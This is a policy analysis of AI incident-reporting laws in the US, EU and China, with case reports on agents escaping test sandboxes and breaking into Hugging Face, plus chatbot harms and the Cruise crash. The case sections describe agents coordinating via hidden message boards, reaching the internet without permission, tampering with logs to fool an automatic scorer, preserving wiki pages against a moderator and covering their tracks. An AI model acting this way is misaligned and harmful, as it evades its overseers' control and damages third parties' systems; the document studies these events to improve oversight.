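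The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or amounts to a widespread infringement, which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if a full one follows. It must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

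Article 26 also requires deployers, the companies that use the system, to report. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. This partly addresses the problem Matias and Zhang raise, because someone who can see the incident must report it even when the developer can't see it.

Article 73 divides reports by territory, so a rare fault could produce one report in Portugal, one in Finland and one in Greece. The article also requires national authorities to notify the European Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, so the Commission should have a record of all three. Whether it notices the connection depends largely on whether it has staff to read the notifications and whether 27 countries describe similar faults in similar words.

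Article 73 requires providers of certain high-risk systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. The same limit applies to medical devices. If diagnostic software harms a patient in Spain, the report goes through the EU's medical-device system, and an AI authority might hear of it only from colleagues.

Little of this reporting system is operating yet. The duty to report under Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. Under that agreement, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate. The postponement does not cover Article 73 itself, but the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has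 little practical effect until the law classifies systems as high-risk.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

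A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines for the vague requirement to report "without undue delay". A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter promises a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within 10 days for a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It also promises to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cyberattacks, the theft of model weights, and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out. The company would report these breaches to the EU even if nobody was hurt, whereas the first heading of SB 53 doesn't require a report to California when weight theft hurts nobody.

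### China's rules on networks, content and flaws

Chinese law sets short deadlines for reporting incidents that affect computer networks. The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*, in force since November 2025, sort incidents into four grades and require reports of the top three. The lowest reportable grade includes leaks of more than one million people's personal data and direct losses above 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000. Most network operators must inform the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure must tell the police and the body that supervises their sector's security within one hour.

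A provincial office that learns of an incident in the two most serious grades must inform the national administration within an hour. In principle, China therefore combines reports of major network incidents faster than the EU or the United States does. The measures cover incidents caused by software defects as well as attacks, so they could apply if an AI agent wiped a bank's records. They would not apply if a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, because that would not damage a network, system or data.

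China has a separate rule for chatbot output, Article 14 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the competent authorities. The provider must also act against users who use the service for illegal activities, and report them. The article sets no deadline in hours. Illegal content in China includes political speech, so a safety analyst would probably have to discard many of these reports.

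China also requires companies to report security flaws, even if nobody has exploited them. Under rules from 2021, a supplier of network products must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. This requirement could apply to a flaw in the software around an AI model. It comes closer to requiring near-miss reports than the network or content rules do, because it covers flaws that have caused no harm. None of these rules deals specifically with an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

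Reporting arrangements are weak in many other countries. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how well prepared 24 countries were for risks from advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The 24 countries were generally better prepared in their laws and institutions. The exchange of risk information across borders was among the most evident gaps.

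That assessment counts publicly visible arrangements in a sample the researchers chose for their own analysis, so the percentage can't be generalized to all countries. It also doesn't measure whether anyone uses existing reporting channels. Still, its result is consistent with the survey of twenty middle powers, many of which had no reporting duty for general-purpose AI. In many places, incidents go unrecorded because there is no office to receive them, and merging existing offices would not fix that.

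### What US federal regulators already collect

Several American regulators receive reports about AI because the AI is part of a product they already supervise. Each is the single national recipient for its type of product, and some collect reports of much smaller events than the state AI laws cover.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a standing order in 2021 that requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash can count if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under 2025 amendments, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes and report some minor ones monthly. The agency publishes the data, but companies can ask it to withhold parts as business secrets. It warns that the counts are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive.

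The Food and Drug Administration receives reports about medical devices, including software that counts as a device. Manufacturers have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if public safety calls for urgent action. If a program for reading brain scans marks a haemorrhage as normal and a radiologist notices in time, the manufacturer may have to report the near miss. The agency will normally publish the report in a database called MAUDE, after removing the patient's identity and any trade secrets. A general chatbot that wrongly tells the patient the scan is normal is usually not a medical device, so this reporting duty does not apply.

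Consumer protection relies mainly on complaints. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. This power lets the Commission demand information in an investigation, but it doesn't require a developer to report anything unprompted. The Commission's Consumer Sentinel database pools consumer complaints from many organisations and makes them available to law enforcement agencies across the country. A restaurant owner's complaint about a false food-poisoning report could be entered there, probably under fraud or business disputes. For physical products, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to report a potentially dangerous defect within 24 hours. That rule might cover a faulty household robot but would rarely cover software sold by itself.

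Rules on cyber incidents catch some AI failures indirectly. Public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on notifying people whose personal data has leaked. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, is meant to require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule to put it into effect was still waiting for White House review on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Meanwhile, CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* asks every organisation that suffers an incident to report it. But if an AI agent damaged a hospital's network, the hospital might describe the damage well without knowing which model was responsible.

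### The federal demand for immediate disclosure

In the autumn of 2026 the White House began pressing developers to report directly to the federal government. Hoefer traces the change to October, when Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a live government site. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force named for the administration's term for advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm.

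The demand has political weight but no clear legal force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. Its leaders nonetheless warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that sells to the government or wants its goodwill has good reason to comply. But the word "immediately" does not specify which events to report, or whether the period starts when the model acts or when an engineer notices.

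The task force may supply those details. At its first formal meeting on 15 October, it assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.) The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. In November it also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site.

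The day after that meeting, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The eighth is to coordinate with affected parties, the ninth is to notify the government, and the tenth is to share information publicly. Hoefer explains that the document creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to all three agencies. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the document followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

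These channels suit early warning better than the state laws do, because a control incident requires no injury, only a significant uninstructed action that breaches the operator's limits. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another firm's servers, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a robot arm without permission causes a control incident that may involve no cyberattack.

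The word "uninstructed" excludes many other dangers. If an attacker hides a command in a webpage and the agent obeys it, the guidance treats the action as instructed and does not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. It treats an operator's deliberate request for help with a weapon the same way. Either could lead to a critical safety incident under the state laws if people died. The planned system under Michael is broader in this respect because it includes jailbreaks, so Washington may soon have two overlapping reporting channels with different definitions.

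The NSA, which helped write the joint guidance, describes control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does. The guidance includes events even if they affect no one outside the developer. The NSA's announcement (NSA, 2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, and gives as examples unsanctioned network activity, the removal of sensitive data and the compromise of systems. If an agent disabled a monitor inside a sealed test environment and did nothing else, a company that had read only the announcement might reasonably decide that it had nothing to report. The guidance also lets each company set its own criteria and severity scores, which will make reports harder to compare.

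The division of responsibilities also remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists areas for future work that include sharing incident information and deciding which responsibilities belong to model developers, the firms that deploy the models, and users.

### Several recipients, one or none

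The table compares the main binding duties in California, New York, the EU, China and two American regulated industries.

| Law | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Confidentiality | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Exempt from public records law | Permitted to legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies; anonymised annual report |
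| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | DIGIT | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Exempt from public records law | Anonymised annual report from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk rules postponed) | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Trade secrets and security interests protected | Immediate notice to the Commission; other countries under confidentiality arrangements |
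| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Trade secrets and security interests protected | Other countries under confidentiality arrangements |
| China, cyber incident measures | Provincial internet regulator; police and sector supervisor for critical infrastructure | Network incident in the top three of four grades | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data | Top two grades go to the national regulator within an hour |
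| US vehicle safety order | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Certain crashes with automation active | 5 days for the most serious | Business secrets withheld | Published |
| US device rules | Food and Drug Administration | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent | Patient identity and trade secrets withheld | Published |

A large disaster could trigger many of these duties at once. Suppose an agent built on a frontier model maintains computers for hospitals in Albany and Lyon. It exceeds its instructions and shuts down both networks, and a patient dies in each city. The model's developer would report to DIGIT within 72 hours, to Cal OES within 15 days, and possibly to Illinois. In Europe, the developer would report to the AI Office. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm that built the agent might also have to report to a French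 authority. If the developer is a listed company and the event matters to investors, it would have four business days to disclose the event. The White House would expect a call immediately, and the hospitals might contact CISA.

All of these bodies would know about the deaths, so splitting the reports would not delay detection, but it could delay finding the cause. The French authority might hold the technical investigation while the hospital in Albany held the only surviving logs, and the short statement in Sacramento might contain neither.

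Other events have one natural recipient. A driverless taxi that injures a cyclist in Arizona concerns the vehicle regulator, and the scan-reading program that missed a haemorrhage concerns the device regulator. Theft of a model's weights that injures no one might reach only the AI Office, unless the company was publicly listed and the loss was material. The risk with such events is that no agency notices a fault that crosses sectors. If the taxi and the scan-reading program use the same image-recognition component, and it fails in poor contrast in both, each agency sees only a problem with the product it regulates. Neither reporting rule requires anyone to look for a common cause.

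Probably no law requires the most common failures to be reported to anyone. The false complaints about gas leaks and food poisoning cause no bodily injury, so they are not critical safety incidents. The agent is not a vehicle or a medical device, so the reporting rules for those products don't apply. Software for landlords' routine paperwork would probably not be high-risk in the EU, even after the postponed rules start. The developer could voluntarily tell the three federal agencies, since the agent did something its operator had not asked for, but only if the developer had noticed the failure.

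A bill in Congress would address part of this gap by requiring AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Companies would have to report an agent that disables its monitor, but they might not have to report one that only fills in the wrong form, depending on how broadly a regulator interprets "dangerous".

### What a recipient may pass on

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist can't obtain one by request. These exemptions remove a duty to disclose the reports but don't by themselves forbid the offices that hold them from sharing them. California's statute allows Cal OES or the state's attorney general to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but they must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the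 developer's cybersecurity and national security. The same rule covers reports from employees who warn the state about catastrophic risks.

The list doesn't mention foreign governments, and it is unclear whether "state agencies" includes New York's, though the phrase most naturally means California's own. A cautious lawyer at Cal OES could read the list as complete and refuse to send a report to New York or the EU, though another could argue that nothing in the section expressly prohibits it. The office has two other routes, but neither is dependable in an emergency. It could ask the developer to send a copy, or it could pass the report to a federal agency, which could forward it because the section sets no conditions on what that agency does next.

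Cal OES must protect summaries of developers' internal-use assessments more tightly, limiting access to staff with a specific need to know. The restriction makes sense for documents that may describe a company's most capable unreleased models, but an analyst who reads incident reports may therefore not see the assessment that would explain an incident.

Both states will publish anonymised and aggregated information, California every year from 1 January 2027 and New York from 2028. California must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. An annual total cannot give timely warning, and it may lack the details another office would need to recognise the same fault, especially if there are few incidents and any description would identify the company.

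Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information such as trade secrets, source code and material that affects national security. Its fifth paragraph explicitly allows them to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but does not require them to. Any exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must also have a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement with those regulators that guarantees an adequate level of protection.

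Without an arrangement, the AI Office cannot send a developer's confidential report to an American or Chinese regulator. It can probably still send a warning, because Article 78 does not affect the authorities' powers to exchange information and issue warnings. For example, a notice could say that a certain kind of agent invents answers when a web form fails, without revealing any trade secret. Its usefulness would depend on how much the authority had to remove. It is also unclear whether a state office such as Cal OES counts as a regulatory authority of a non-EU country and could sign an arrangement, or whether only a federal agency could.

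China's 2021 vulnerability rules are stricter in one respect, because they prohibit anyone from giving undisclosed vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. A Chinese laboratory that found a serious flaw in an American company's agent software could tell that company, but would have to wait until the information was public before telling the AI Office or another American developer whose software had the same flaw.

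Under SB 53, developers could follow a federal reporting standard instead of reporting to California. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those of SB 53. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, the state will treat it as compliant for as long as it does so, and failing to meet the standard becomes a breach of Californian law. Because Cal OES can designate a guidance document, a voluntary federal practice could become enforceable against any developer that chose to follow it.

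The October practices would be a poor candidate for the federal standard. They cover many more minor events than SB 53 does, but they leave out disasters that result from human instructions, such as a weapon that a user built with a model's help. The process Michael is designing might come closer. The federal standard need not require any report to California, so a developer could satisfy state law without sending Cal OES anything. The office's annual report covers only incidents it has reviewed itself, so it would omit such a case unless a federal agency sent the office the details.

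## Case reports: who knew what, and when

In 2026, AI agents caused a series of incidents that these laws mostly did not require anyone to report. The public record shows roughly when each developer, victim and authority learned of them. In most cases the warning came late because the developer noticed late, and reporting thresholds were so high that nobody had to tell officials about the early signs. Divided jurisdiction probably did more harm in the slower case of chatbots hurting their users. Having a second agency helped after a robotaxi crash in 2023.

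### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the usual safeguards and tried to seal the test environment off from the internet. Agents running on two of the models escaped the environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model OpenAI never intended to release.

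Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report the company published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on an internal service, creating a message board, and reached the internet | One team saw an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access | No known report |
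| 26–27 June | Took control of the internal service | Responders traced an alert to the hacking test and the board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | No known report |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the compromise and repaired the service; testing resumed | The service's vendor learned of a flaw in its software |
| 8–13 July | Regained internet access, rebuilt the board and broke into Hugging Face | No alert reached the researchers running the test | No known report |
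| 16–17 July | Continued inside OpenAI's own network | Read Hugging Face's notice and asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion that week, told the public and law enforcement |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of a research cluster before staff stopped them | An alert on 19 July led staff to the link with Hugging Face on 20 July | The public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July |

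OpenAI therefore had a warning about six weeks before the break-in, when one of its teams saw agents communicating and going online in ways that nobody had authorised. On 27 June other staff found the message board again. Yet according to OpenAI's technical report, the board's existence and significance were "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the service failure a week later. Their repairs accidentally wiped the board, and the agents had a new one the day after testing resumed. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

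One company held all of these observations, under one management and with no confidentiality rules between the teams, yet they did not reach the people who needed them. A single national authority could fail in the same way if different desks handled the May and July reports.

Identifying the source of the attack, by contrast, did require two organisations to compare records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous system of agents had carried out from start to finish, but the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI's alert on 19 July did not indicate a connection either. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the name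 of an OpenAI server. The two companies established the link that day.

They had been in touch three days earlier, when OpenAI asked about its own data. The break-in was already over by then, but if they had compared technical details, they might have stopped the agents before the agents took control of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July.

The first public explanation was also partly wrong. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models had been looking for the answers to the test. The outside investigators later told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An analyst who had filed the July notice under theft of test answers would therefore have missed it when searching for attempts to deceive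 an evaluator.

### Whether the law required a report

Nobody died or was injured, so the breach could only be a critical safety incident under the fourth heading of the state laws, which covers models that deceive their developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), splits that heading into three elements, and a developer has to report only if all three are present.

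First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this may have happened, since the models got around their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information. But they also think it could be argued that the models just used every means they had, and in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August reports supplied much of the missing evidence. Agents had tampered with records of their own actions to mislead the program that scored the test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that there was little sign of agents trying to mislead human reviewers. Deception is now easier to show than in July, though a lawyer could still argue that a scoring program is neither a control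 nor a monitor.

The second element is that the deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. The test was meant to bring out hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment, and as far as they know nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. The wording supports their reading, because it excludes only tests designed to elicit the particular behaviour.

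The third element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, seems to them the hardest to establish. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They also point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make its possible misuse more serious, so a demonstration of skill can't be enough by itself. But OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. After saying this in public, the company would find it awkward to argue that the event revealed no new danger, but its statements don't settle whether there was a materially increased risk of a disaster on the scale the statute specifies.

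Arnold and Llerena also complain more broadly that the test is circular. Officials often can't decide whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has grown, without the details that a report is supposed to give them.

California's officials reached their view at least 16 days before the detailed reports on the agents' deception came out. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office later told the newspaper that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but did not say which requirement the hack had not met.

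The finding did not delay the warning about the break-in. OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection, whereas a report to California would have been due only on 4 August. The high threshold mattered more in May and June. If the law had also covered agents that reach the internet without permission, and the 15 days had started on 26 May, the state would have received a report by 10 June, a month before the attack. For the alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, the second day of the break-in. New York's 72-hour limit, which was not yet in force, would have required that second report by 30 June.

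Even a timely report might have changed nothing. OpenAI's on-call staff could see what the agents were doing and still thought the test could continue, and a state official with a short statement of the facts would have had less to go on. The report would have been most useful to someone who had seen similar reports from other companies and could tell that the behavior was not peculiar to one training run.

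The EU's rules also left it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The duty to report serious incidents begins when a company places a model on the European market, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and the model chiefly responsible was never for sale. But GPT-5.6 Sol had been released by late August, so this argument against a duty to report covers only part of the event. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy think tank cep, asks the Commission to clarify how it will treat incidents that occur before a model reaches the market. The incident report that the Commission has publicly confirmed receiving from OpenAI concerns a different event, on a German website.

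With no clear duty to report, information reached governments informally. KQED noted that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Fifteen states then demanded that evidence about the breach be preserved, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. Members of Congress demanded records, with little success. Jurisdiction was divided here, but all the inquiries began after the public announcement, so they can't have delayed it.

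### What the outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study its models' behaviour. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning, and no regulator had comparable access. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

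The terms of the investigators' review excluded most of the evidence that would show who knew what, and when. Mission Local reports that the review covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the observations in late May and the week in which OpenAI discovered its own role. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of those matters.

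Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that investigators at OpenAI had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers, when they tried to look into a broader pattern of agent activity (Geo News, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, 2026). OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Outsiders can't resolve this dispute, because the one independent review did not cover it.

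### The wiki, and what other companies found

Soon after the Hugging Face breach became public, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. In two of the four accounts, the agents had only read data. The owner of such a service might have seen at most one odd login and had no reason to connect it to an attack on another company.

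The event on the German website, DseWiki, had started earlier. DseWiki was a nearly abandoned site for programmers that anybody could edit. OpenAI's agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, according to a timeline by the software developer Willison. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, swapping answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ.

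Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers who later studied the wiki inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. The researchers discovered the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters published their findings on 4 September and reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. It said that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

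Later in September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. If OpenAI filed it after 4 September, the Commission could have first learned of the event from the newspapers. TNW points out that nobody stole anything from the wiki and that no one has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the deadlines in the EU's code of practice clearly applies. Filing may still have been the cautious choice, since the Commission had gained the power to fine such companies a month before.

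Within hours of the Reuters story, a German researcher named Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search sites other than the wiki for the same odd usernames and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most had only a handful of posts, and much of the evidence is unconfirmed. The volunteers could read the messages but usually could not tell which company had been running the agents.

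This case comes close to a pattern that no one holding only part of the evidence could see. The chemistry teacher had a few strange posts, the German moderator had spam, and neither could have known about the other. The volunteers found the connection by running one search across many sites, as a central incident office might, and they needed no legal powers because the sites were public. But they couldn't find out who ran the agents, because those records were inside the companies. A central office could get them only if it had the power to demand information.

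OpenAI was best placed to see the pattern among its own agents. Between 26 May and 2 June, one of its teams saw forbidden internet access, other agents used exposed credentials to create a page on Hugging Face, and the moderator in Germany deleted the first wiki posts. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity on Hugging Face was connected to the later attack, so these may have been separate episodes of similar behaviour. But OpenAI could have searched its records for all of them. On 16 September it published six more incidents from the previous six months and a framework for reporting such behaviour (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In these incidents, agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet and hidden their mistakes.

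No developer can search another's records, and this separation seems to have hidden more than state or national borders did. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing models from OpenAI and a second laboratory. It identified 19 cases in which a model had gone beyond the scope of the test, and told OpenAI on 3 August that two of them involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute knew of all 19 because it tested both companies' models, but OpenAI could have learned of two at most from its own models' behaviour.

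In May 2026, before any of this became public, METR published a wider review based on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. So a pooled account of the general problem, to which OpenAI had contributed, existed about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, the on-call staff let the test run on 27 June.

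Anthropic disclosed further cases of late detection in October. It took more than two months to notice the false tip that the Philadelphia police received in July, and the State Department had the first of the visa applications roughly five months before the public heard of them. The police and the department had these submissions from the first day but could not tell what they were, because only Anthropic's logs connected them to a model under test. A lower reporting threshold or a merger of regulators would therefore not have helped until Anthropic noticed the events.

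### Chatbots and their users

The agent incidents left logs that somebody could eventually read in one place. The evidence that chatbots were harming some of their users was much more scattered. Doctors, families, courts and consumer protection officials each had part of it, and combining those parts took more than two years.

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested, in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He based this on how the products work and had no cases to report. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character Technologies, which makes role-playing chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son that February. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much. The company later admitted that before the release, some of its expert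 testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

Official attention followed in August 2025, when 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about harm to children. The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company's own systems had flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers.

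The first large-scale figures came from a developer, OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The company could therefore see far more possible cases than a psychiatrist with three puzzling patients. The figures don't show that the chatbot caused or worsened anybody's condition, because people already in distress also turn to chatbots.

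Splitting up the reports probably delayed detection in this case. Psychosis and suicide were common long before chatbots, so a few extra cases in one clinic or one state would not have stood out. But merging the attorneys general into one office would not have given it the doctors' notes or the families' transcripts. No health regulator was collecting these cases the way regulators do for drugs, so a hospital that suspected a connection had no obvious place to report it. OpenAI had the conversations and the number of users, but it had no duty to publish either.

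### The Cruise crash

An older case shows what a second authority can add. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order of 24 October, the video Cruise showed them ended when the taxi first stopped, and the company did not mention that the vehicle had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's permits 11 days later.

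Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the department the complete video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials at several meetings from seeing it properly. The firm also found that staff did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the meeting with the DMV. On either account, the department left the meeting without knowing about the dragging.

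Cruise's incomplete account caused the delay. The crash was plainly reportable and the company knew what had happened by the following morning, so neither the reporting threshold nor late detection explains it. Contact between two agencies ended the delay within ten days. A single regulator that had seen only the shorter version would have had nobody to correct it. But having two agencies helped only because they were allowed to talk to each other and did. Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports to the federal vehicle regulator, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

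### What case reports leave out

These events are an unusual sample because all of them became public. In late July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. It added that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers did not mean that nothing had happened there. Meta's disclosure soon afterwards confirmed this. Companies that search their logs and publish the results look worse than those that don't search, so ranking developers by their number of known incidents could put the most careful one last.

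The sample also favours events that somebody eventually traced to an AI system. If officials rejected a false form and no developer ever looked for it, the case won't appear on any list. Such cases would be the best evidence that splitting reports loses warnings, but they can't be studied.

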